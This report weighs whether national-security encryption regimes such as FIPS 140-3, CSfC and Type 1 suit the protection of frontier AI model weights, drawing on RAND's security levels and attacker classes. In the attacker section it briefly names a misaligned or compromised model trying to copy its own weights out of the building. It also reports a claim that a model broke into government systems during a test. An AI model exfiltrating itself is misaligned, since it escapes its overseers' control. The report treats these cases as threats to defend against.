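# Whether national-security encryption regimes are the right benchmark for protecting frontier model weights

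## What the encryption regimes require, and three ways to use them as a benchmark

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training adjusts them to improve the model's performance, and the final weights represent most of what the developer paid for. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other hardware without the developer's permission and without the filters and usage limits on the developer's own service.

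An encryption regime is a government's set of rules on which algorithms, products and designs may protect which data, and on who checks them. The United States has written very detailed rules for its agencies, and some proposals would hold AI companies to the regimes that cover classified data. Judging such a proposal requires knowing what the regimes demand and of whom. It also requires knowing what the proposer means by "benchmark", which can refer to at least three different demands.

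### The path that weights take

A weight file is large, though not so large that theft becomes impractical. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. That fits on a drive the size of a paperback, and a connection of one gigabit per second carries it in about four and a half hours. (The trillion is a round figure for illustration; developers often keep the real counts to themselves.)

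The weights start out in a training cluster, which for a frontier model means thousands of accelerators (GPUs or similar chips) working on one model together. No single chip holds the whole model, so each keeps a slice in its memory and trades results with the others over fast connections. The cluster periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy from which training can resume after a crash. A checkpoint usually takes up more room than the bare weights because it includes the training algorithm's own bookkeeping, and a long run can leave many checkpoints in storage. From storage the weights may cross a link to another site before reaching the serving machines, which load them into accelerator memory and answer users' requests. A popular model runs on many groups of these machines at once, each with its own copy. Researchers also want access. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and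 colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting weights, lists fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) among the jobs that need the weights directly, alongside training and inference.

Security engineers distinguish between data in transit over a link, at rest in storage, and in use by a processor. Model weights pass through all three states, often several times a day. They are in transit when they move between chips, between cluster and storage, or between sites. They are at rest in checkpoints, and in use throughout training and whenever the model answers a question.

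Encryption works well for data in transit and at rest, because nobody needs to read the data until it arrives or someone opens the file. Protecting data during computation is harder. An accelerator multiplies plain numbers, so it has to decrypt the weights before using them. Thiergart and colleagues therefore call for tamper protection around every part of the chip that holds unencrypted confidential data. A model that serves customers day and night is constantly in use, but the regimes for classified data consist largely of rules for transit and rest.

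### FIPS 140-3, CSfC and Type 1

FIPS 140-3, the US federal standard for encryption modules, is the least strict of the regimes. A module is the hardware or software that encrypts data and holds the keys. Its vendor sends it to an accredited private laboratory, which tests it against the standard and sends a report to a programme that NIST, the US standards agency, runs jointly with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. The programme's reviewers issue the certificate. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025) describes this arrangement, which dates from 1995. Before then, each government office had to judge encryption products for itself.

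A certificate carries one of four levels. *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (Cooper and Schaffer, 2019) covers areas including physical security, authentication, self-tests, and the handling of keys and other sensitive parameters. According to the Federal Register notice that announced the standard (2019), the four levels date back to a working group of the early 1990s, which wanted one standard to serve both low-value administrative data and data on which lives depend, in locations ranging from guarded facilities to completely unprotected ones. The appropriate level therefore depends partly on how exposed the module is. A modest module in a guarded facility and a strong one in an unprotected location may both be sensible choices, so a proposal that asks for a high level should explain where the module will be used.

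FIPS 140-3 covers what US officials call controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, and this scope matters most for the benchmark question. For this data, NIST treats unvalidated encryption as equivalent to plaintext. But a FIPS certificate alone does not qualify a product to protect classified data. That is easy to miss when a proposal promises "national-security grade" encryption but names only a FIPS level.

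As National Manager for national security systems, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets encryption requirements for the government systems that handle classified or military and intelligence information. According to *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements* (Stern, 2026), these include most Defense Department and intelligence agency systems, from classified networks to GPS and weapon systems.

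NSA's Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC) programme lets the owners of these systems use ordinary commercial products, provided they layer them. Its Rule of Two requires two independent layers of encryption, so that one flaw does not expose the data. On a link between two sites, an inner device encrypts the traffic, an outer device encrypts it again, and the devices at the far end remove the layers in reverse order. NSA's *CSfC Customer Handbook* allows either layer to be a VPN gateway or a device using MACsec, a standard for encrypting traffic at the level of the network hardware. Because the layers have to fail independently, the devices must differ. *Commercial Solutions for Classified*, an NSA briefing by Dunker and Green, applies this to a link over the public internet. NSA used to require two vendors, but the equipment maker Curtiss-Wright reports in *Leveraging Secure Commercial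 Routing Technology to Protect Data-in-motion* that the agency now allows both layers to come from a single manufacturer.

Approval in CSfC happens in stages, and different people are responsible for each.

- Products: a commercial laboratory tests each one against a published security profile under a government scheme called NIAP. The product also needs a FIPS certificate, and its maker must sign an agreement with NSA that includes a promise to fix vulnerabilities in good time. NSA then adds the product to its components list.
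- Designs: NSA writes and approves these itself, and publishes them as "capability packages".
- The finished installation: an authorizing official in the customer's own organisation, the person who formally accepts the risk of running the system, signs a registration form. NSA checks it against the design and registers the installation, typically for a year.

An agency needs NSA's approval to deviate from the published design, and it must meet the latest version at each renewal. So FIPS 140-3 is one of several CSfC requirements.

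CSfC also has a design for stored data, which can protect information up to Top Secret with two independent layers of encryption. NSA states that the protection holds while the device is powered off or no user has logged in. That suits a lost laptop, but a checkpoint store that feeds a training run stays switched on and unlocked for months, and during that time the design protects little beyond the drives that technicians remove. The other three published designs, for mobile devices, campus wireless networks and links between sites, protect data in transit but not data in use.

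Type 1 products are the strictest category. The official definition, which NIST reproduces under *NSA-approved product*, covers equipment that NSA has classified or certified for encrypting classified information, and that the developer built using NSA processes and NSA-approved algorithms. Because NSA vouches for the device directly, users don't add a second commercial layer to make up for doubts about the first. Curtiss-Wright's *What is NSA Type 1 Encryption?* (2021) states that the devices protect data from Confidential to Top Secret and that some of the algorithms are classified. Only US government users, their contractors and certain federally sponsored bodies can obtain the devices.

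Type 1 and CSfC are hard to rank by strictness alone, since both can protect data up to Top Secret. They differ mainly in that the government controls who may build, certify and own Type 1 equipment. In its FAQ *Commercial Solutions for Classified* (2017), NSA reported that its policy makes CSfC the first option to consider, with government-built equipment still available for needs that nothing else can meet. Someone who argues that weights deserve "real" classified protection, meaning Type 1, is therefore asking for more than that policy requires for many Top Secret systems.

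Proposals also mention CNSA 2.0 and Impact Level 6 (IL6). CNSA 2.0 is NSA's list of algorithms for national security systems. It specifies AES-256 for bulk encryption and two quantum-resistant algorithms, ML-KEM-1024 for key agreement and ML-DSA-87 for signatures. According to Stern, new acquisitions must be quantum-resistant from 2027. IL6 is the Defense Department's category for cloud services that handle information classified up to Secret. STIG Viewer's *The Mission Owners must select and configure a cloud service offering* (2025) reproduces the IL6 rule, which requires dedicated infrastructure in facilities approved for classified work.

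### Whom the rules bind

FIPS 140-3 (Cooper and Schaffer) binds federal agencies and covers cryptographic modules that others operate for them under contract. It is optional for private firms, which NIST says "can use" validated modules to protect their sensitive information.

NSA's rules apply to national security systems, a term Congress has defined. Under the statute, as printed in Justia's *2018 US Code* (2018), and the matching definition published by NIST, an agency, its contractor, or another organisation acting on its behalf must run the system. The system must also meet one of two conditions. The first is that its function involves intelligence activities, cryptologic work for national security, military command or weapons, or is critical to the direct fulfilment of a military or intelligence mission. (Payroll and similar office systems do not count as critical.) The second is that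 procedures for classified information protect the system at all times.

Whether a system counts as a national security system does not depend on how valuable its data is or how dangerous the data would be in the wrong hands. Machines that a company runs for itself are not a national security system, even if they store the weights of the most capable model in the world.

The definition applies to systems, so one company can have some systems that meet it and others that don't. If a developer supplies a model to the Defense Department and runs it there on a classified network, that copy of the weights is in a national security system, and NSA's rules apply to the encryption protecting it. The rules don't apply to an identical copy in the developer's commercial cluster, although stealing that copy would give a thief the same weights. A harder case would be a cluster on which a company trains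 a model solely for an intelligence agency. Its function might well involve intelligence activities, but lawyers could argue about whether the company operates it on the agency's behalf.

NSA writes in *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) that it is not using the requirements to dictate algorithms to anyone outside national security systems, though it expects some outsiders to adopt them for interoperability. The rules affect private companies mostly as sellers. A vendor whose product lacks the listed algorithms cannot sell it to protect a national security system unless NSA has given specific written guidance otherwise. Many vendors therefore have a reason to build the algorithms in, and their other customers then get them too.

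None of these regimes, by its own terms, requires an AI company to protect its own weights on its own commercial machines. A government customer could still impose the same requirements by contract, or a legislature could include them in an AI statute. Anyone who claims that a company already has this duty should be able to cite the clause that creates it. Establishing that no law applies requires checking the AI statutes as well as the encryption rules.

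### Three meanings of "benchmark"

Someone who calls the regimes the right benchmark for weights may want a law or contract that requires the company to comply, so that a regulator or customer could penalise it for failing. Or they may want the company to buy the same products as a government agency and configure them the same way, whether or not a law requires it. The most demanding reading is that stealing the weights should be at least as hard as stealing a classified file, however the company achieves this.

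The example in the table below is a company that trains a model in one data centre and has to get the finished weights, two terabytes, to a second data centre several hundred kilometres away, connected by a leased fibre. In the first three rows, the company has no government customer for the model. In the last row, the second data centre runs the model for the Defense Department on a classified system.

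| How the company moves the weights | Legal duty | Same products | Equal resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One software tunnel without any certificate | None applies, so no breach | No | Very unlikely |
| Two gateways from NSA's components list, set up to NSA's published design | None applies, so no breach | Yes, for CSfC | Depends on what lies at each end |
| Guards carry drives that the company encrypts with its own tools; nothing crosses the fibre | None applies, so no breach | No | Possible |
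| Two listed gateways as above, for the Defense Department, without registration at NSA | Breach | Yes, for CSfC | Depends on what lies at each end |

The company with the single uncertified tunnel can truthfully claim to comply with every encryption rule in these regimes that applies to it. Most people who worry about stolen weights would find that unsatisfying, and it shows that a legal benchmark is worth little until someone enacts it.

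The company has set up the two gateways roughly as an agency would, which is possible because the components are commercial and the design is public. But it cannot get the installation approved, even though the products are approved. NSA describes the customers who register installations as "Departments, Agencies, and Services" of the US government. The form also needs the signature of an authorizing official, and a private company acting for itself has no such official. If the proposer meant Type 1 products, the company could not even buy them unless it became a contractor or found a federal sponsor.

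Those gateways might make the weights as hard to steal as a classified file while they cross the fibre. But an agency's link joins two networks that operate at the same classification level, and its gateways are backed by physical security requirements, an incident procedure, and an official who answers for the risk. If identical gateways connect two storage systems that several hundred employees can reach from ordinary laptops, a competent thief will ignore the fibre. Even for the fibre, Thiergart and colleagues list it as an open question whether long-distance links can withstand the strongest states with several validated encryptors in series, and their draft instead sends large transfers of weights between sites on encrypted physical media.

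That is roughly what the company with the guarded drives does. It fails any test based on a product list, because it has no listed gateway and uses its own encryption, but a spy who taps the fibre gets nothing. The risk is now in the drives, the keys and the people who carry them. Whether this protection equals that of a classified link depends on which attackers one considers and how good the company's home-made encryption is. Past experience with home-made encryption is worrying, which is one of the better arguments for requiring approved products even when the goal is equal resistance to attack.

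The company in the last row breaks the rules using the same devices, settings and fibre as the company in the second row, which breaks none. The only differences are the customer and a missing registration. Registration matters because NSA uses it to check the installation against the design, review deviations and make the owner catch up with the current version every year. If a private company copies the design once and never updates its installation, the installation will diverge from the design and nobody outside the company will notice.

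A security chief who objects that she cannot buy Type 1 equipment is responding to a demand that she use the same products as national-security systems. An official who tells her this is no excuse probably wants equal resistance to attack, which requires a different kind of evidence. An auditor can compare a company's gateways with NSA's components list in an afternoon. To establish equal resistance, somebody has to estimate what it would cost a capable intelligence service to steal the weights, through the fibre link or by any other route.

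## Setting out the case for classified-data standards

Most people who want AI companies to meet national-security standards have not said which encryption rules they mean. They ask for "military-grade" security or protection equal to that of Top Secret data, without specifying products or algorithms. Anyone who wants an encryption regime as the benchmark therefore has to build the case from arguments about security in general.

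### What the proposals ask for

Much of the debate uses a scale that RAND, a non-profit research organisation, set out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each of its five levels, SL1 to SL5, corresponds to a class of attacker. For each level, RAND describes a benchmark system, the minimum measures that it thinks would stop those attackers. It drew up the benchmarks with help from 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

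| Level | Attackers it should stop | Encryption and keys | Government rules that RAND borrows from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | At least 128-bit encryption in storage and over untrusted networks | None for protected data |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate-effort attempts | At least 256-bit encryption in storage; keys in a management system; no unencrypted weights on public links | None for protected data |
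| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | As SL2, with keys on machines that have no less secure uses | NIST SP 800-171 and CMMC 2.0 Level 3, for contractors holding sensitive unclassified data |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing, with keys that never leave the protected area of the chip | FedRAMP High, for cloud services; insider-threat rules for classified data and nuclear weapons |
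| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No way to recover a lost key; at least 256-bit encryption for data leaving an isolated network | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information (TS/SCI) |

Confidential computing, which appears at SL4, uses hardware to isolate data in use from the machine's operator and host software, and can prove what code is running. RAND noted in 2024 that the versions available for GPUs did not yet protect against physical attacks.

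RAND asks for 256-bit keys at SL2 and does not ask for longer ones at higher levels. Above SL2, the levels differ mostly in how few people and programs can reach the unencrypted weights, and in how much data can leave the machines that hold them. One SL3 option lets researchers run any code on a server that sends out at most 400 kilobytes an hour. At that speed, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years. RAND advises assuming that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file, but copying a tenth of the file would still take about 28 years.

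RAND includes no NSA-approved encryption product at any security level, whether a Type 1 device or a product from the CSfC components list. It borrows the content of government rules but doesn't require the approval that normally goes with them. At SL3 a company implements SP 800-171 "or equivalent". At SL4 it applies the FedRAMP High controls but need not obtain the certification, and at SL5 it needs no government accreditation.

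Some approved encryption may still be required through references to other standards. SP 800-171 covers controlled unclassified information, for which NIST recognises only validated encryption, so a company that followed the standard closely would probably buy FIPS-validated modules. The TS/SCI requirement is harder to interpret. An agency sending TS/SCI data between sites would need NSA-approved encryption, and "equivalent" protection might mean the same devices or just devices that are as good. RAND refers readers to "relevant government bodies" for the full specification.

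At SL5, RAND asks for a tamperproof enclosure that meets an encryption standard, "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6". FIPS 140-3 has only four levels, so the "6" is presumably a slip. RAND adds that meeting the standard might not be enough and that companies should get specialised guidance from the national security agencies.

RAND's benchmark is equal resistance to attack. RAND intends its levels to inform security teams' decisions, not to serve as a complete standard or a compliance regime. It also reports that its experts disagreed widely about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Anyone who claims that a list of products delivers SL5 has to address that disagreement.

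In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025), a political scientist who has written about the harms of excessive government secrecy, argues for legal requirements that increase with a model's risk. He would leave low-risk models almost alone. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to meet transparency and safety evaluation requirements, and the state would enforce secrecy for assets such as weights. High-risk models would require government-audited data centres, staff with federal clearances, and a new classification system that treats the models as state secrets.

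Arnold doesn't name an encryption standard, but classifying the models could indirectly bring them under NSA's rules. Those rules still wouldn't apply to a company that serves its own customers, unless the federal partnerships Arnold also proposes made it a contractor.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the first-named author of the RAND report, wants the United States to have the option of SL5 without deciding yet who must use it. Nevo asks the government to license or release anti-tamper technology that it has been reluctant to share. The Defense or Energy Department would run small pilots and then lead construction of full SL5 data centres, owned by the government and operated by public-private partnerships, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Every quarter, NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would test important AI systems by attacking them, using undisclosed software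 flaws, physical intrusion and employees' credentials. Lawmakers could later require companies to adopt the tools, reward them for doing so, or leave the choice to them.

This is the equal-resistance benchmark in almost pure form, because a system passes by withstanding people who break into things for a living. (A government-owned data centre might still bring NSA's encryption rules with it, depending on what it was for.)

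Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, lean towards a legal duty, since they want Washington to treat the security of frontier AI companies as its own responsibility rather than a private business decision. Some advocates would go further and copy the working practices of classified programmes. Research staff would work in SCIFs, rooms or buildings accredited for the most sensitive intelligence, and data centres would have no connection to outside networks, even those that serve customers. This proposal comes closest to requiring the same equipment that an agency uses.

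### Weights as state secrets

Governments classify information because disclosing it would damage national security. If stealing a model's weights would do similar damage, it is odd to protect a submarine blueprint with approved encryption but let a company's security team choose how to protect the weights. Arnold compares the situation to that of private nuclear facilities and bioweapons laboratories, which no government would leave to defend themselves against foreign intelligence services.

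Stealing model weights is in one respect worse than stealing the blueprint for a submarine. The blueprint thief still has to build the submarine, but a stolen model works as soon as the thief has machines to run it on and has pieced together its architecture. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The figures date from 2024 or earlier, but the gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of using a stolen one matters more than the exact amounts.

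In 2026 the US government acted as though it took the comparison between model weights and classified data seriously. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes an executive order that gives the government a "voluntary" preview of new models before anyone else, with a classified threshold deciding which models count. According to Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026), the government restricted foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's latest models a few days after the order, and the company temporarily disabled them in response. Both measures are evidence that officials think the models matter to national security, but they control who may use a model and don't establish how a company should store the weights.

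The case for classified-data standards assumes that theft would give a hostile state a dangerous capability that it could not soon get another way. RAND excludes models whose weights are public, since there is no value in guarding one copy when anyone can download another. Guarding weights also has less value if a rival's own model, or an open one, catches up within months. Rules written for secrets that stay valuable for decades would then be expensive for what they protect.

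Even if the premise is true, it shows only that weights deserve strong protection. A company could accept the premise and still decide to spend its money on guards and staff vetting.

### Experience and independent approval

The NSA has spent decades protecting American secrets from foreign intelligence services and breaking into other countries' communications, and it has learned things that a company cannot learn from published sources. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by highly resourced states had never become public. A security team that bases its plans on published incidents will therefore underestimate its opponents and may never realize it.

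An encryption regime can pass on some of NSA's knowledge without revealing it. When NSA publishes a design with two independent encryption layers, a company can copy the design without learning what NSA knows about single layers failing. This is probably the best argument for using the encryption regimes in particular. A good commercial team could work out most security measures for itself, but NSA knows far more than any AI company about what foreign codebreakers can do.

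Experience with classified-data regimes carries over to model weights only if the people who want weights use the kinds of attack that the regimes address, and if the regimes work. RAND's list of organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security includes several US intelligence agencies, which casts doubt on the second condition.

In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Mythos, an Anthropic model, had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. According to Blaze News, he attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, the head of NSA. The Associated Press, citing an unnamed official, reported only that Mythos had identified weaknesses in sensitive government systems during a test. Both accounts are second-hand, and it is unclear from either whether the encryption failed or something around it did. But if Warner's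 version is even roughly right, a company that faithfully copied classified practice would have copied its weaknesses too.

The case for independent approval starts from AI companies' incentives. Nevo argues that they underinvest in security because a company bears only a fraction of the harm when somebody compromises its systems, and because a company that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors who don't. The companies' published commitments at the time seemed to support this. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both companies may have tightened their plans since, but each can still change its own plan.

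It is also hard for outsiders to find out how well a company protects its models. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a cross-industry group working towards SL5, estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and pointed out that nobody states this publicly. In December 2026, Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relayed a *Financial Times* report that placed those two companies at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report. A year and a half after Thiergart's estimate, the public still depended on unnamed insiders for this information. An independent approver could at least disclose which companies had passed.

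Other dangerous industries already work this way. A later RAND review of seven compliance regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, found that they aim to improve security by enforcing common standards. The bodies behind these regimes include federal agencies and industry consortia, so someone can support independent approval without supporting approval by the NSA.

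The argument assumes that the approver examines the safeguards that would stop a theft, keeps examining them as the system changes, and wants the same outcome as the company's customers. The last assumption is open to doubt. RAND lists deliberate backdoors in algorithms as one way into a system, and it cites work on Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that NIST standardised and that many cryptographers believe the NSA had weakened.

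RAND and Nevo also prefer a different kind of outside check. RAND wants an accredited third party to test the system from SL2 upwards, and adds an elite outside team at SL3. Nevo's quarterly attacks are a harsher version of this. When a team tries to steal the weights and fails, that is evidence of how well the weights themselves are protected, rather than of how good the encryption products are, which is what product approval assesses. The two checks are compatible, but a company with money for only one would have good reason to choose the attack team.

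### Time, comparison and customers

Supporters of the benchmark doubt there is time to write a new security standard, which takes years. Arnold notes that secure data centres and protected supply chains take years to build, while models improve within months. On the present path, AI will probably automate AI research before any company reaches SL5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, which describes the group Thiergart co-leads. The encryption regimes already exist, and a company could start copying the NSA's published designs now.

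Another advantage of the national-security regimes is that NSA maintains them. In December 2026, NSA called certain discoveries by leading AI companies a "significant threat" to encryption, though Daily Sabah reports that a joint statement with other US officials described the risk as neither immediate nor widespread. If an algorithm did fail, NSA would be responsible for naming a replacement for the agencies that follow its list. A company that designed its own scheme would have to notice the problem and choose a replacement on its own, and its competitors might choose differently.

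A common standard also makes companies comparable. RAND observes that organisations without a shared yardstick can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what robust security requires, which becomes a problem when their failures affect everyone else. A government deciding which of two developers may hold a dangerous model learns little if both simply promise "industry-leading encryption". It would learn more by requiring the same certificate from both and seeing whether each could produce it.

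The case depends on the standard fitting well enough that adapting it doesn't use up the time saved, and on companies being able to buy equipment that meets it. Thiergart is sceptical about parts of the wider package. She thinks US clearance procedures are too slow for an industry where many technical staff are not American citizens, and that strict compartmentalisation would reduce productivity too much. She would reuse existing government solutions where possible and build new ones elsewhere.

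Encryption may be one of the easier parts to reuse, since a gateway works the same way whoever programmed the model. But RAND's SL5 benchmark depends partly on hardware that does not exist yet, a secure module that holds the weights and runs the model without ever releasing them. The rules for encrypting links and stored data can't speed up the development of that module.

RAND also warns that an overly prescriptive framework can distract an organisation from its own needs. For example, two companies could each spend a year obtaining a certificate that makes them comparable, while leaving a spare copy of their weights on a research server.

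The remaining argument is that some companies have to comply anyway. A developer that runs its model on a classified Defense Department network has to hire people who understand NSA's requirements, buy approved equipment and learn to keep the paperwork current. It could then extend these arrangements to its commercial systems for less than a newcomer would pay. It would also have a strong reason to, because a thief would probably target whichever copy of the weights was easier to steal.

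The government buys enough AI work to make classified-data standards relevant. Nevo reports that the value of AI-related federal contracts rose by almost 1,200 per cent between August 2022 and August 2023, to $4.6 billion, though only part of that work would be classified.

The savings depend partly on the developer running the classified system itself. If it hands the weights to an agency, or to a cloud provider with an approved secret region, that organisation does most of the compliance work and the developer may learn very little from it. Nevo expects some of this, since in his account agencies apply security tools to systems after receiving them from AI companies.

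The commercial side must also be similar enough to the classified side for the same equipment to work. A classified deployment may be a modest number of machines running models for cleared users, while the commercial business also trains the models and serves the public from many places at once. Approved gateways that are fast enough for the classified system might be far too slow for the commercial one, and a company can find out only by checking the speeds its own links need.

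## Comparing the attackers the regimes assume with those who want weights

Whether NSA's experience carries over to weights depends on who wants them. The encryption rules mainly anticipate an enemy who can get the protected data but not the keys. For example, an intelligence service might tap a cable or record traffic on a network it controls, or someone hostile might pick up a device that a soldier lost. The encryption then has to withstand as much time and computing power as a government will pay for.

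### Secrets that have to last

The encryption often has to hold for a long time. *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, in Tom's Hardware, quotes the NSA on information that "needs to be protected for many decades". An informant's name can stay sensitive for the rest of the informant's life, and a navy may operate a class of submarine for forty years.

Spies can exploit this through "collect now, decrypt later", which Entrust's *CNSA 2.0* calls "harvest now, decrypt later". The devices at the two ends of a link normally use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key, then encrypt the traffic with a faster cipher such as AES. An eavesdropper who can't yet read the traffic can record and store it along with the key agreement. Once a powerful enough quantum computer exists, the eavesdropper can use it to work out the key from the recorded agreement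 and decrypt everything sent under that key.

NSA (2022) warned that a large enough quantum computer could break the public-key systems in use today. NSA (2024) says that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the main algorithms at risk, need replacing whatever their key size. CNSA 2.0 changes the key agreement and signature algorithms but keeps AES-256, because AES-256 is not the weak point.

If a secret keeps its value for L years and a computer that can decrypt it is T years away, an encrypted recording made today is dangerous only if L is greater than T. A recording made s years from now is dangerous if L is greater than T − s.

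Suppose, for illustration, that a quantum computer able to break today's key agreement arrives in 2036. A secret that must last thirty years would still be sensitive then, even if it was recorded in 2006. Weights that lose their value in three years would be worthless by then if they were recorded before 2033. The AI company therefore has until 2033 to change its key agreement, while the agency is already late. The agency also needs more time to change, because NSA expects that deploying new cryptography across all national security systems can take 20 years or more. A company with a handful of data centres should be able to move faster.

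Some weights may stay sensitive for more than three years. A model that could help someone make a pathogen stays dangerous after better models appear, at least until equally capable weights are public. Old weights can also reveal something about newer ones, since RAND thinks a thief might infer a model's architecture from the structure of the weights. Both are reasons to adopt quantum-resistant key agreement early, especially if the vendor has already built it in. But they are weaker than the reasons an intelligence agency has, and a company with a limited security budget could sensibly put other work first.

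The company's other traffic may be a better target for this kind of collection. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) covers the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, which are spread over code, documents, messages and people's heads. Some of them can be explained in a short conversation. A company that moves its weights only on guarded drives still sends such material between its offices every day, and a few years of it would interest an attacker.

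### One large file in constant use

Stealing model weights is a different task from stealing classified documents, because the weights are one very large file that machines read all the time, while classified documents are mostly small files that people read now and then.

The size of the weights helps the defender. An engineer can steal a design secret by memorising it, but nobody can memorise two terabytes, and RAND notes that copying so much data without permission is easier to monitor or prevent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that algorithmic insights, unlike weights, generally can't be isolated as a single digital object. A company can at least aim to keep every copy of its weights in a few known places.

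Weights are easier to steal because they are in constant use. A ministry can lock a document in a safe overnight, but a company that locks up its weights stops serving its customers. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes facilities for running models with little connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because the same restrictions limit their general use.

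Many people and programs can also reach the weights. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how many staff should have authorised access. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls drastically, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Every program that loads the weights is another possible way in, and a clearance system designed for human readers does little to control those programs.

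Finally, an attacker needs to copy the weights only once. An agency that loses a document can often limit the damage by changing a code, moving an agent or redesigning a part, and its other documents stay secret, but a company can't change what its stolen weights can do. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

### Five classes of attacker

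The figures in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* indicate how strong the thieves might be. RAND's five security levels are based on five classes of operation, OC1 to OC5. Each class can do everything the classes below it can.

| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with some expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking tools and servers |
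| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has far fewer resources but already has access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | One year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, access to communications networks |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

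RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. The budget for each category covers a single operation and leaves out what the state has already spent on tools. If an intelligence service bought a software flaw for $500,000 last year to use on another target, using it again costs far less than the $500,000 a security team might estimate for the break-in.

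Thiergart and colleagues use the OC5 figures as the threat their draft SL5 standard must meet. They mainly consider a company close to fully automating AI research, which would earn more by using its models for internal research than by serving customers. They also add an attacker that RAND's scale leaves out and that rules for protecting documents have never had to address, a misaligned or compromised model that tries to copy itself out of the building. They class this as a distinct form of insider threat but have not yet written specific measures against it.

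Most of the 1,000 people in an OC5 operation would not be codebreakers. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* lists hackers, social engineers, saboteurs, surveillance experts, logistics specialists and handlers of human agents, working for years on several approaches at once. Strong encryption on a link hinders only some of them.

### Sorting the 38 ways in

RAND groups 38 attack vectors, which are ways to steal weights or get closer to them, into nine categories. It doesn't sort them by how much encryption helps, so the sorting below is this report's reading of RAND's descriptions, based on the following rule.

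Suppose a company encrypts its weights on every link between sites and on every drive it knows about. It uses approved products in two independent layers, set up correctly and kept current, while the rest of its security is ordinary. An attacker then carries out one of the vectors in the form that leads most directly to the weights.

- Encryption *stops* the vector if the attacker ends up with nothing but unreadable data.
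- It *hinders* the vector if it blocks some of the forms that RAND describes, or forces the attacker to take a further step.
- It *leaves the vector open* if the attacker gets about as far as they would have without it.

| RAND's category | Vectors | Stopped | Hindered | Left open | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | Hostile code reads whatever the machine has decrypted |
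| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | Encryption hides passwords on a link, but a stolen login opens the data |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | Vetted algorithms and a second layer make one flaw insufficient |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | A forgotten copy is safe only if someone encrypted it |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | The attacker works through the model or its software |
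| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | A tapped link yields nothing readable |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | 0 | 6 | 1 | Drives are unreadable once removed, but running machines are not |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | A storage supplier without the keys learns nothing, but a rigged component works from inside |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | Recruited staff already have working access |
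| **Total** | **38** | **1** | **13** | **24** | |

The only attack vector in the "stopped" column is eavesdropping and wiretaps, and its placement there depends on the classification rule. RAND's description of this vector also includes microphones and hidden cameras, which encryption does nothing against. Under a stricter rule, the vector would move to "hindered" and the "stopped" column would be empty.

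Side-channel attacks and password cracking count as open here but could be classed as "hindered". Some approved modules protect against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from a device's power use, radio emissions or noise. Approved products may also enforce better passwords than staff would choose. If both vectors moved to "hindered", 22 would still be open.

Encryption's usefulness varies most against physical attacks. In one burglary that RAND cites, thieves incapacitated the guard at a Chicago data facility and took servers. If those servers had held well-encrypted weights, the thieves would have gained little beyond the hardware. But attackers posing as overnight cleaners at a London bank installed keyloggers, devices that record what people type. RAND concludes that encryption alone doesn't keep data from attackers with physical access, because they can wait for a legitimate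 user to unlock it.

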